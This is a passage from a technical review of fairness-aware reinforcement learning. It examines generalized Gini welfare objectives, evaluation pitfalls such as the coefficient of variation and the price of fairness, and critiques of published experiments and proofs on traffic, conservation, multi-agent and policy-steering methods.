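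The floor on probabilities is also much weaker once there are states. In a bandit, it guarantees data on every arm. In a longer task, a useful state may be reachable only by taking ten particular actions in a row. If each action has a floor probability of 0.05, the floor alone guarantees a visit only about once in ten trillion episodes on average.

The method of Do and colleagues comes closer to neural training because its SquareCB version can use a network as the reward predictor. The guarantee then depends on how quickly the network's prediction errors fall, and there is no general bound on that rate for deep networks. The theorem also assumes that contexts arrive independently of earlier actions. This may be reasonable when each round serves a new listener, but it does not hold for a traffic light, where cars held back at one step are still waiting at the next.

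## What deep reinforcement learning experiments found about average return

In most experiments with neural policies, training on a GGF objective instead of the average raises the GGF score, narrows the gaps between users and lowers the average return. The size of the drop in average return is harder to establish, partly because most of the papers publish plots without numbers, and partly because the measured drop depends on how well both policies learned.

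### Measuring a trained policy

Most of these experiments measure inequality by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the users' returns divided by their mean. Used alone, the CV can favor an outcome that is worse for every user. For example, returns of (1, 1, 1) have a CV of 0, while returns of (6, 2, 4) have a CV of 0.41. When the CV is computed on costs, it can rise even if everyone benefits. If two roads have waiting times of 10 and 20 minutes, the CV is 0.33, and cutting both waits by 5 minutes raises it to 0.5.

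The CV also counts a return below the mean the same as one equally far above it. The returns (2, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 6) have the same mean and the same CV of 0.35, but with weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) their generalized Gini welfare is 3.29 and 3.43, respectively.

An evaluation should therefore report the GGF score, the average, the lowest and highest returns, and the CV together. The GGF score is the quantity that training was meant to raise, and the average helps to explain a change in it, because the score equals the average times one minus the inequality index. For two users, that index is proportional to the CV:

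$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \bar v\,\big[1 - (w_1 - w_2)\,\mathrm{CV}\big],$$

where $\bar v$ is the average, assumed positive. With weights (2/3, 1/3), a policy that lowers the CV from 0.6 to 0 has a higher score as long as it gives up less than 20% of the average.

The GGF can also be used to evaluate policies that were trained on a different objective. *LEMUR* (2026) presents a method that learns a set of policies from the preferences of several teachers, and scores the set by the highest GGF of any policy in it. On a simulated running robot, with five seeds, this score was much higher than that of an earlier method, PbMORL. However, the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. If ten policies all have a true score of 5 and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 6.5. Re-evaluating the chosen policy on new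 episodes removes this bias.

### The price of fairness and its baseline

The price of fairness compares the average return of a GGF-trained policy with that of a policy trained on the average:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\bar v_{\text{baseline}} - \bar v_{\text{fair}}}{\bar v_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

For waiting times, it is the increase in the average wait divided by the baseline's average wait.

The baseline alone determines an upper limit on the fair policy's percentage drop in average return. A policy's GGF score never exceeds its average, and a policy that maximizes the GGF has a GGF score at least as high as the baseline's. The fair policy's average is therefore at least the baseline's GGF score, so the drop cannot exceed the baseline's inequality index. If the baseline returns (6, 2, 4) and the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the limit is 15%. A measured drop of 25% would mean that training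 has failed, because the fair policy would score below the baseline even on the GGF.

An underestimate of the average return lost to fairness is harder to detect. Suppose the best possible average is 10, the baseline reaches only 8 and the fair policy reaches 7.6. The measured loss is 5%, but the fair policy is 24% below the best possible average. If the fair policy reached 8.4, the measured loss would be negative. No policy can exceed the best possible average, so a negative loss means that the baseline did not reach it or was trained on something else.

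A fair policy can appear to improve average return because the baseline was poorly implemented. Zimmer and colleagues nearly doubled the performance of a published baseline by normalizing the network's inputs, adding bias units and using a better advantage estimate. A fair policy with 80% of the improved baseline's return would still have a return about 60% higher than the original baseline's.

### Species conservation, traffic lights and data-centre bandwidth

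In the main comparison with a single policy, Siddique and colleagues (2020) trained three standard algorithms and their GGF versions on three simulated problems, using halving weights.

| Problem | Users | Choice at each step | Training runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | 2 species | one of five conservation measures | 50 |
| Traffic lights | 4 roads | one of four light phases | 50 |
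| Data centre | 16 computers | bandwidth for each computer | 20 |

The experiments used DQN, A2C and PPO on the first two problems, but only A2C and PPO on the third because its actions are continuous. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units. The main text and appendix show the results as plots, and the appendix tables list only training settings. The plots show which policy did better, but the study doesn't give exact figures for how much average return was lost by optimizing for fairness.

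In the conservation problem, sea otters eat abalone, so protecting one species can harm the other. The policy's input is a coarse count of each population, with 21 levels for otters and 39 for abalone. The available actions are to do nothing, introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poaching, or split effort between the last two. The simulation also includes oil spills, which kill otters.

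All three standard algorithms had higher average densities than their GGF versions, and a random policy had the lowest. The GGF versions all had higher GGF scores, lower CVs and a higher density for the scarcer species. Siddique and colleagues repeated the experiment with the second weight a tenth of the first, or about (0.91, 0.09), and reached the same conclusions. With these weights, by the two-user formula, lowering the CV from 0.6 to 0 justifies giving up as much as 49% of the average, compared with 20% under the earlier weights.

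The traffic problem simulates one intersection with eight lanes. Each green phase lasts ten seconds, with four seconds of yellow when the lights change. All six learned policies had shorter average waits than a fixed cycle whose timing had been tuned over many simulations. The standard algorithms again had better averages than their GGF versions but worse GGF scores and CVs. GGF-PPO had the best GGF score. Judging from the training curves, Siddique and colleagues describe the loss in average performance from optimizing for fairness as limited.

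Another experiment varied the traffic over the day, with different patterns for morning, afternoon, evening and night. GGF-PPO had longer average waits than PPO but a much higher GGF score. Varying the traffic is a useful check because a ranking of roads that is right in the morning may be wrong at night. However, both policies were tested on the same daily pattern they were trained on.

Under a GGF, a random policy can beat every deterministic one, which could give policy-gradient methods an advantage over GGF-DQN. GGF-DQN did well in the conservation problem but worse than the two policy-gradient methods in traffic. Siddique and colleagues suggest that traffic calls for randomness because the policy sees only part of the situation. But ordinary DQN also had long average waits there, so the difference may come from the learning algorithm. Testing one trained GGF-PPO policy twice, once with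 sampled actions and once with its most probable action, would isolate the effect of randomness.

Siddique and colleagues found similar traffic scores at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999. They conclude that 0.99 is sufficient except in problems with a difficult structure, and that GGF-PPO's policy is close to the best one for long-run average reward. The first conclusion is reasonable for this intersection, but the second does not follow, because two policies with similar scores can both be well below the best.

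The data-centre problem has 16 computers connected by 20 switches, with 80 queues in total. If $a_i$ is the bandwidth given to computer $i$ and $q$ is the longest queue, that computer's reward is

$$a_i - 2 a_i q = a_i(1 - 2q).$$

The factor in brackets is the same for everybody, so equal bandwidths give equal rewards. One baseline always gives every computer the maximum bandwidth, which makes its rewards perfectly equal by this formula. It still had the lowest GGF score of the policies compared, presumably because full bandwidth lengthens the queues. GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO had higher GGF scores and lower CVs than the standard versions, but also a lower average bandwidth. With sixteen users, weights that halve at each step fall so steeply that this experiment comes close to testing the minimum instead of a moderate GGF.

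### Several agents with separate policies

A single controller can rank all the users and learn from all their advantages. When each intersection or computer has its own policy, an agent usually observes only its own surroundings and the rewards of its own users. To follow the GGF gradient, it needs the other agents to share their users' advantages and the estimated returns used to rank them.

An agent needs the estimated returns of the other agents' users to determine which of its own users are badly off relative to the rest. It also needs those users' advantages to learn how its actions affect them. Suppose two agents serve one user each, and the rank weights are 2/3 for the worse-off user and 1/3 for the better-off user. The first agent's user is better off. If that agent takes a nearby resource, its own user's advantage is +1 and the other user's is −1. The combined advantage is 1/3 −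 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent learns not to take the resource.

Without the other agent's advantage, the result would be +1/3, and the agent would learn to take it. A rank weight is always positive, so when an agent learns from only one user's reward, the weight changes the size of the learning step but not its direction. Sharing estimated returns is therefore not enough to make such an agent give anything up.

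In Zimmer and colleagues' method, each agent trains its own critic and sends its advantage estimates to the others. The critic sees only local observations, but the estimate includes the reward the user received, which other agents' actions can affect. During execution, agents send only their estimated returns to their neighbours. In a fully decentralized version, agents also exchange advantages only with neighbours during training and count all other advantages as zero, so an agent ignores any harm it does to users outside its neighbourhood.

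Communication between agents is modest. With ten agents, three neighbours each and batches of 50 steps, each agent sends about 12 numbers per step during training, or 6 in the decentralized version. Agents using FEN, an earlier method by Jiang and Lu (2019), each send about 30 with the settings used in the comparison. FEN estimates the average utility through repeated rounds of messages between randomly chosen agents.

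### Self-oriented and team-oriented networks

An agent that learns from all users' advantages receives a noisy signal, because a bad result for another user may be unrelated to the agent's own action. Early in training, this noise can prevent the agent from learning even the basic task. Zimmer and colleagues therefore give each agent two policy networks, each with its own critic, in a design called SOTO.

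The *self-oriented* network learns to serve the agent's own users. It passes its proposed action probabilities to the *team-oriented* network, which also receives the agent's observation and its neighbours' estimated returns. The team-oriented network learns from the combined advantage of all users. It can copy the proposal when the agent's users are worse off than their neighbours, and in other cases it can learn when to depart from it.

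At first, each agent acts through its self-oriented network. The probability of using that network falls steadily and reaches zero halfway through training, after which only the team-oriented network learns. After every batch, each agent randomly picks which network to use next, and only the network that produced the batch learns from it.

The experiments used PPO, weights that halve at each rank, and five training runs per method. Numerical results were published only for Job Scheduling, an easy problem in which four agents share one resource. In the table, "plain" means the same GGF objective without the self-oriented network, and "local" means decentralized. The first version of FEN assumes that agents know the average utility. The price and score columns are calculated from the published averages.

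| Method | Resource use | Price | CV | Lowest utility | GGF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 1.00 | – | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| FEN | 0.93 | 7% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.18–0.19 |
| Plain | 0.91 | 9% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.21–0.22 |
| SOTO | 0.91 | 9% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| FEN, local | 0.72 | 28% | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Plain, local | 0.79 | 21% | 1.12 | 0.02 | 0.08–0.09 |
| SOTO, local | 0.87 | 13% | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.09–0.10 |

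These scores measure expected welfare, which is the average of the GGF over episodes. Because a GGF is linear in the sorted utilities, this average equals the weighted sum of the average lowest utility, the average second-lowest, and so on. The published averages include the lowest and highest utilities, and the resource use appears to be the total of all four, so only the split between the middle two is unknown.

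This is one of the few cases with a reliable baseline for measuring the loss in total resource use due to fairness, since the selfish agents use the resource fully and no policy can do better. The plain GGF method and SOTO lost 9% of the total but raised the score from 0.07 to about 0.21, out of a possible 0.25. The standard deviations of resource use were 0.04 to 0.07 for FEN, the plain GGF method and SOTO, so the difference between losses of 7% and 9% is not meaningful.

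The decentralized versions did much worse. Agents in this problem can communicate only within one square, and this is probably why: an agent holding the resource often does not know who is waiting. Local FEN had a lower CV than local SOTO but used less of the resource, and the two had about the same GGF score.

The second network made no difference in Job Scheduling but helped in Matthew Effect, a harder problem in which ten agents collect resources on a grid. Agents become larger and faster with each resource they collect, so early advantages grow. SOTO achieved higher total income and greater equality than the plain version, whether trained with a GGF or α-fairness. It took 34 hours to train, compared with 30 for the plain version. These results, like those from the remaining problems, appear only as plots.

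Zimmer and colleagues tested several explanations for SOTO's advantage:

- Replacing the self-oriented network with a random, untrained one made the results clearly worse, so the benefit does not come merely from extra inputs.
- Training one network first on its own reward and then on welfare worked at first, but the network lost its earlier skill as the welfare signal took over.
- Completing the self-oriented training before starting the team-oriented training needed more data than switching gradually.

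Together, these tests are good evidence for keeping the two networks separate in Matthew Effect. Critics given all agents' observations produced the lowest CV in Job Scheduling but did poorly in Matthew Effect.

### How FEN reaches equal misery

In FEN, a high-level controller decides whether an agent should pursue its own reward or follow one of several other sub-policies. When several agents chose poor sub-policies at once, the average return fell. Because FEN defines fairness through the coefficient of variation (CV), other agents then had an incentive to lower their own returns to match the average, which reduced it further. Zimmer and colleagues saw this happen in several problems.

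The spiral was most damaging in a traffic problem with nine intersections, each controlled by its own agent. FEN had a lower CV than random control but the longest total waiting time. Training its first sub-policy for 400 episodes before the controller took over only delayed the decline. The simulation can reach complete gridlock, after which no action improves the traffic for the rest of the episode.

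SOTO reached the lowest waits in this problem. Selfish agents did worse than a fixed cycle, because an intersection that clears its own queue sends the cars to its neighbours. The decentralized version of SOTO also had a shorter total wait than WQMIX, which learns cooperative policies without a fairness objective, probably because WQMIX's training did not find the policy with the shortest total wait. The measured price of fairness is therefore negative against both the selfish agents and WQMIX.

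Two further tests checked whether the comparison was unfair to FEN. Giving FEN the neighbours' estimated returns as extra inputs did not improve its results in Matthew Effect. Training its controller on the GGF gave a good total income, but a CV no better than that of ordinary FEN or SOTO. FEN may still have been at a disadvantage because the developers of a competing method tuned it.

Equal returns are also a poor target when users have unequal opportunities. In a modified Matthew Effect, one of the three resources was available to only two of the ten agents. With FEN, these two agents did not collect more than the others, so they left an available benefit unused. SOTO with α-fairness collected much more of the restricted resource. A GGF version of SOTO also beat FEN on efficiency and equality.

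### Fair training with independent learners

In *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) ask whether fairness needs a special architecture. Their method, FAPPO, gives each agent an ordinary PPO policy and a local critic. A second version, AT-FAPPO, adds an attention mechanism that lets agents select relevant information from one another.

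The first test used a grid of ten squares with three agents and random movement, and the second used a variant of Matthew Effect with ten agents. On the grid, both versions of the method had a higher total reward and a lower coefficient of variation (CV) than every baseline, including SOTO and FEN. In Matthew Effect, they had a high total, a low CV and a high minimum. The bar charts do not include GGF scores, and the paper does not state how many training runs the charts summarize.

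The formulas do not explain these gains. They make each agent's return depend only on its own policy, so the rank weights change only the agents' learning rates. The paper also states that each agent uses the team reward. If that reward is a single shared number, all agents have the same return and cannot be ranked. A well-off agent would not learn to give up reward for the sake of equality in either case. The higher total reward suggests that FAPPO optimized the task better than the baselines, which could also raise the minimum.

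### Preferential treatment

A designer may want equity but also want to favour certain users, such as traffic on a road used by ambulances. *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) extends fair training to this case and adapts existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms to it.

Preferential treatment changes the evaluation as well as the objective. If one user should receive twice as much as the other, returns of (6, 3) meet the target, but their CV is 0.33. One remedy is to divide each return by the user's entitlement before measuring inequality, which gives (3, 3) and a CV of zero.

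Yu and colleagues also develop a DQN-based method that adds information to the state and learns stochastic policies, whereas GGF-DQN cannot deliberately randomize. The method works with or without preferential treatment. They report experiments in several application domains that support their methods.

### Penalizing a gap instead of raising welfare

A two-user GGF penalizes the gap between the users' returns with a coefficient of $(w_1 - w_2)/2$. This coefficient is always below one half, so a gain to the better-off user still raises the score. If it were above one half, reducing that user's return would raise the score even if nobody else benefited.

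Fair-PPO, from *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lacks this safeguard. It penalizes the difference in reward between agents with and without a sensitive attribute. One part of the penalty compares the rewards the two groups have collected, and the other compares the critics' predictions. In the test problem, agents grow and harvest berries, and half of them can move only every second turn.

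In the four settings with the smallest gap under the main fairness measure, the faster agents received 45% to 56% less reward than under ordinary PPO, and the slower agents received 44% to 53% less. Since both groups' averages fell, ordinary PPO would score higher under every GGF applied to those two averages. A gap measured in units of reward also halves when all rewards halve, so a smaller gap need not mean that the slower group is better off relative to the faster one.

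The penalty as printed also gives the policy no direct gradient unless the policy and critic share parameters, because collected rewards are constants during differentiation and the critics' predictions depend on the critics' parameters. This may be why La Malfa and colleagues found no clear trend as they varied the strength of the penalty's two parts.

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title that adds a hospital simulation. They report that performance was comparable to that of other fair reinforcement learning methods, and that efficiency fell but inequality in the population as a whole did not rise.

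### When fairness costs nothing

Most of the experiments that train on a GGF come from the same small group of researchers. Siddique co-wrote the 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025 studies, and Weng co-wrote the first three. The problems described here are all simulated and have 2 to 18 users. The 2020 and 2021 studies use halving weights almost entirely, and neither varies the weights in problems with more than two users. They therefore do not show how the average return given up for fairness changes between a mild GGF and one close to the minimum.

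*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024), from a separate group in Montréal, explains why the loss in average return can vary so much between problems. It studies users, such as machines that compete for one repair crew, whose situations would develop independently if they did not share a limited resource. When all the users' processes are identical, maximizing a GGF reduces to maximizing the users' total return over *permutation-invariant* policies, which do not depend on how the users are labelled.

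If the users also have the same starting conditions, a policy with the highest possible average return can be made fair without lowering that average. Shuffling the users' labels at random before each episode gives every user the same expected return, equal to the old average. The GGF of these equal returns is that average, and no policy can have a higher GGF than the best average. Maximizing the GGF therefore doesn't reduce the average return, whatever the rank weights.

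This result applies to welfare of expected returns. One machine may still wait much longer than the others in a single episode, which would lower expected welfare. The result also fails when users differ, as with otters and abalone or roads with different amounts of traffic. The average return given up for fairness therefore depends heavily on how much the users' circumstances differ, so a measurement from one problem is a poor guide to others.

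When users are identical, the reduction allows the use of existing algorithms that optimize the total reward. One example is the Whittle index policy, which assigns each user a priority based on their current state and serves those with the highest priority. For more general problems, Tu and colleagues train a neural policy on the proportion of users in each state instead of a separate description of every user, so the input size depends on the number of possible states, not the number of users.

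In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) add a central process, such as a platform, that interacts with many participants. They extend the reduction to a wider class of concave, symmetric welfare functions. When the participants are identical, the problem becomes maximizing the platform's return plus the participants' average return over permutation-invariant policies. Their neural policy decides how many participants in each state receive an action, and a priority-based sampler keeps the total within the resource limits. They report that the method achieves strong fairness results and remains scalable. The earlier experiments could not test scalability because they had at most 18 users.

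## Changing the fairness weights after training

A policy network trained for one set of rank weights may be a poor choice for another. Suppose a controller can give two users expected returns of either (9, 3) or (5, 5). With rank weights (0.6, 0.4), these score 5.4 and 5.0, so training settles on (9, 3). If a regulator or a new client later asks for weights of (0.9, 0.1), the scores become 3.6 and 5.0. The network has only learned to produce (9, 3), so the operator would normally have to retrain it.

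Recent research offers two ways to apply new fairness weights after training. The network can take the weights as an input, or the operator can leave the trained policy as it is and adjust its action probabilities during use.

### One network for many weightings

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* (Siddique et al.) builds on Envelope Q-learning, a 2019 method for linear weights, where each weight stays with a particular user regardless of who is worse off. An Envelope network takes the state and the weights $\omega$ as inputs and predicts a return vector for each action. The program picks the action whose predicted returns have the highest weighted sum. Training draws the weights at random. Because the reward vector doesn't depend on the weights, one recorded step can train the network for many weightings.

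The policies that Envelope tries to learn form the *convex coverage set* (CCS). A return vector $V$ belongs to this set if some linear weights $\omega$ make it at least as good as every other achievable vector $V'$:

$$\sum_i \omega_i V_i \ge \sum_i \omega_i V'_i.$$

If the achievable returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), all three belong to the CCS, since (6, 6) scores 6 under equal weights and the other two score 5.

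Siddique and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a GGF, so that $\omega$ holds rank weights. They present three versions.

F-MDQ uses the same target as GGF-DQN, with the weights as an extra input, so it shares GGF-DQN's problems with random next states and with reward from earlier in the episode.

FN-MDQ adds the accrued reward to the state so the policy can help users who have received little so far. But the printed formula still compares actions by $\mathrm{GGF}_\omega(Q)$, where $Q$ predicts only future reward. In the paper's example, where the users have accrued (10, 0), the formula picks future rewards of (5, 5) over (0, 10), the mistake that the accrued reward was meant to prevent. The formula has to apply the GGF to the sum of the accrued vector and the discounted prediction.

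FNS-MDQ also randomizes its actions. Its target uses

$$\sum_{a'} \mathrm{GGF}_\omega\big(\pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a', \omega)\big),$$

where $\pi(a' \mid s')$ is the probability of action $a'$. Scaling every return by a positive number scales the GGF by the same number, so this sum is just the average of the actions' separate scores. An even lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gets 3.33 with weights (2/3, 1/3), and no lottery can ever beat its best single action. To give credit for randomizing, the program must average the return vectors first and then apply the GGF, which gives 5.

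A program that follows the printed formulas for FN-MDQ and FNS-MDQ would therefore miss much of the benefit that the paper attributes to memory and randomization.

### Fair policies outside the convex coverage set

When policies must be deterministic, the CCS may not contain a policy with the highest GGF, although Siddique and colleagues claim that it always does. In the earlier choice among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with rank weights (2/3, 1/3), (4, 4) has the highest GGF, but no linear weighting selects it. If the first user has weight $a$ and the second $1-a$, then (10, 0) scores $10a$ and (0, 10) scores $10(1-a)$. At least one of these scores is 5 or more, while (4, 4) always scores 4.

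The last step of the proof by Siddique and colleagues is wrong. The proof fixes one order of the rank weights, which makes the GGF formula a linear sum, and finds a policy in the CCS that maximizes that sum. It then repeats the argument for every order. In the example, this gives (10, 0) when the first user has the larger weight and (0, 10) when the second does. Each policy scores 6.67 under the order that favors it, but a GGF takes the lowest sum over all orders, so a single policy has to do well under every order.

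With mixtures allowed, the claim does hold for welfare of expected returns. The achievable expected returns then form a convex set, so by the minimax theorem the vector with the highest GGF also maximizes some linear sum with weights from the permutahedron. Here the best mixture has expected returns of (5, 5), and the linear weights are (1/2, 1/2). Those weights don't distinguish the even mixture from the alternatives, though, because (10, 0), (0, 10) and every mixture of the two score 5.

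An operator who has stored a set of policies trained on linear weights must therefore also choose the probabilities for mixing them. Given estimated return vectors for the stored policies, this is the same linear program as in a bandit problem with known average rewards. Suppose two policies return (6, 5) and (2, 8). Under rank weights (0.55, 0.45), the best choice is to always use the first policy. Under (2/3, 1/3), the best choice is to use the second policy in one episode out of seven and the first in the rest. Each user's expected return is then 5.43, and the score is 5.43, compared with 5.33 for the first policy alone. The networks need no further training, but the result is limited by the quality of the stored policies and the accuracy of their estimated returns.

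For applications that rule out lotteries, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) offer a more suitable set, the *Lorenz front*, in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*. They compare policies by the sums $L_k$ of the $k$ lowest returns and discard a policy only if another policy's sums are all at least as large and at least one is larger. The two unequal policies both have sums (0, 10), and (4, 4) has sums (4, 8), so all three stay. Since a GGF increases with every $L_k$, the Lorenz front contains the best deterministic policy for any rank weights.

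Lorenz Conditioned Networks, an algorithm by Michailidis and colleagues, trains one network to choose actions that lead to a requested return vector. A separate setting lets the operator also keep less equal policies. The researchers report better results than common multi-objective methods in tests on planning transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, particularly with many objectives.

### When memory makes a policy fairer

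Siddique and colleagues' proof that history-dependent policies are fairer has the same gap as their example. The proof compares these policies with a stationary policy that, from some point in the episode, maximizes the GGF of future reward alone, but the best stationary policy does not necessarily do this.

A small example shows how the cases differ. A policy visits the same state twice and each time gives one unit to either the first or the second user. The rank weights are (2/3, 1/3), and there is no discounting.

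| Policy | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first user | (2, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A coin flip each time | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Whoever has less so far | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For deterministic policies, memory raises both the welfare of expected returns and expected welfare, because without it the policy must make the same choice twice. If the policy can randomize, the 2020 lemma implies that memory does not raise the welfare of expected returns, but it still raises expected welfare. The claim therefore fits F-MDQ and FN-MDQ, which choose actions deterministically, better than it fits policies in general.

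Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* that fairness within every run requires optimizing expected welfare. They present an algorithm that trains decentralized policies for this objective, the one for which memory matters most.

### How well the multi-weight networks did

Siddique and colleagues tested their algorithms on the sea otter and abalone problem and two others. In one, the agent collects gold, gems and stones on a 5 × 5 grid, where a stone is worth 0.4 and each other item is worth 1. In the other, an online store chooses to advertise one of its seven products or to show a general advertisement.

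The baselines were Envelope; GPI-LS, which prioritizes the linear weights to train on; and Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), the method that Michailidis and colleagues adapted. Each algorithm had five training runs with different random seeds.

The new algorithms had the highest GGF scores in all three problems, according to bar charts that average over each algorithm's set of policies. In the grid problem, FNS-MDQ had the best score despite a higher CV than the other new methods, because it collected more in total.

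The numerical results are for *hypervolume*, the volume between a reference point for the worst possible returns and the returns of the policies in the set:

| Method | Species (× 10⁴) | Resource grid (× 10⁵) | Advertising (× 10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 10.17 ± 0.22 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
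| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

FNS-MDQ clearly leads only in the resource grid. In the advertising problem, the differences between methods are far smaller than the spread of most results. Hypervolume also measures the range of available trade-offs, not fairness. From a reference point of (0, 0), policies with returns (9, 1) and (1, 9) together cover an area of 17, while a single policy with returns (4, 4) covers 16. Yet with weights (2/3, 1/3), the (4, 4) policy has a higher GGF score than either of the other two.

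Siddique and colleagues tested weights not used in training, (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), on the species problem. The new algorithms produced more balanced densities than Envelope. But in Envelope, the weights (0.9, 0.1) mean that one species should be favoured, so unequal densities are the intended result. The paper requires GGF weights to be sorted from largest to smallest, which makes (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) identical. The test therefore covers only two objectives, a steep GGF and the plain average.

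None of the baselines optimizes a GGF. The experiments are evidence that training on a GGF gives better GGF scores than training on linear sums, but they do not show how much welfare an operator loses by using one network for many weightings. Measuring that loss would require comparing the network with separate policies for several rank weightings, each given the same amount of training.

### Steering a frozen policy

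In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, Siddique and colleagues start from a policy that maximizes total reward and leave its parameters unchanged. They train a separate critic, QFair, to predict how each action will affect welfare. The operator needs access to the policy's action probabilities and must be able to observe every user's reward during use.

Training QFair takes three steps:

1. Run the frozen policy, but take a uniformly random action 10% of the time.
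2. For every step, record the accrued reward vector and the amount by which the step raised its GGF score.
3. Train a network on these records. Its inputs are the state and the accrued vector, and its output for each action is the further rise in welfare to expect after that action.

QFair therefore estimates expected welfare, not the paper's stated goal of welfare of expected returns.

During use, the program reweights the frozen policy $\pi$. With $A$ for the accrued vector,

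$$\pi'(a \mid s, A) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\lambda\, Q(s, A, a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, \exp\big(\lambda\, Q(s, A, a')\big)}.$$

The strength parameter $\lambda$ sets how far the critic can move the policy. At $\lambda = 0$, the policy is unchanged. Actions with zero probability under the frozen policy stay at zero, so as $\lambda$ grows, the probability concentrates on the action with the highest predicted welfare among the rest.

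The formula comes from maximizing the predicted welfare gain while limiting the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities. The derivation keeps $Q$ on its original scale and uses one value of $\lambda$ in every state.

The implementation instead rescales the critic's outputs in each state to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two actions, the rescaled outputs are always −1 and +1, whether the actions differ in welfare by 0.001 or by 10. A trivial difference or an error in the critic shifts the policy as much as an important difference would.

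If the frozen policy gives the better action a probability of 0.1, that probability rises to 0.45 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.86 at $\lambda = 2$. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches only 0.05 at $\lambda = 2$, so a nearly deterministic policy is hard to steer. The paper's tables of training settings don't list the strengths that Siddique and colleagues used.

With steering, the operator can adjust $\lambda$ at any time, but changing the rank weights requires a new critic because QFair learns from welfare scores computed with one set of weights. The operator can recompute these scores from the recorded reward vectors without running the environment again. In the experiments, QFair trained for 500,000 steps and the original policies for a million, so replacing the critic takes less training than retraining one of those policies.

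QFair can also undervalue plans that take several steps. Its welfare predictions assume that, after the next action, the agent returns to the behaviour in the recorded data, which comes mostly from the frozen policy. Suppose the worst-off user benefits only if the agent walks five squares to the left, but the frozen policy always turns back. QFair then predicts almost no benefit from one step to the left, even though taking all five would produce a large benefit.

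### Harvest-Regrow: more reward, but not for the worst-off crop

In Harvest-Regrow, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with patches of apples, melons, berries and wheat. Melons are worth more but regrow slowly, wheat is worth less but regrows quickly, and berry yields are random. The four crops are the users. Siddique and colleagues compared ordinary algorithms, steered versions and versions trained on a GGF, using five random seeds for each.

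The last column of the table shows the GGF score for weights that halve at each rank, calculated from the published averages. When the score depends on the split between the two middle crops, the column gives a range.

| Method | Total reward | Worst crop | Best crop | GGF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 47 |
| Steered PPO | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 59–64 |
| GGF-PPO | 483 | 52.12 | 203 | 79–87 |
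| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 600 | 40 |
| Steered A2C | 695 | 0.02 | 625 | 51–56 |
| GGF-A2C | 614 | 0.00 | 613 | 41 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 506 | 37–39 |
| Steered DQN | 639 | 0.22 | 574 | 47–51 |
| GGF-DQN | 619 | 0.05 | 559 | 45–49 |

GGF-PPO earned 31% less total reward than PPO but raised the worst crop's reward from almost zero to 52. Steering raised PPO's total reward by 15% but left the worst crop's reward at 0.03. The best crop still supplied 90% of the steered policy's reward, compared with 42% for GGF-PPO.

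Siddique and colleagues describe the steered policies as "not only fair but also efficient". The results support claims of efficiency and higher welfare well. Compared with PPO, steered PPO has a higher average for the worst crop, the best crop and the two middle crops combined. The fairness claim has weaker support, because the coefficient of variation (CV) fell mainly through gains in one or both of the middle crops, and the worst crop still received practically nothing. The published CVs also seem to be on a scale where 1 means that one crop has everything, whereas the usual formula would give 1.73 for four crops. On that scale, the drop from 1.00 to 0.88 for steered PPO is a move from complete inequality to slightly less than complete inequality.

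The paper also proves that the original policy's welfare is at least its total reward times the smallest rank weight. With halving weights, this minimum is 700/15 for PPO, or about 47. PPO's actual welfare is also about 47, because a policy that gives all the reward to one user scores exactly the minimum. The guarantee therefore does not rule out the most unequal outcome possible.

Steered PPO earned a higher total reward than ordinary PPO, so ordinary PPO had not found the best policy for total reward. GGF-PPO's total is 40% below the steered policy's 804, compared with 31% below ordinary PPO's. Steering may have raised the total because every harvest increases welfare, so QFair can correct ordinary mistakes as well as unfair choices. Steering PPO with a critic trained on total reward would show how much of the improvement is due to fairness.

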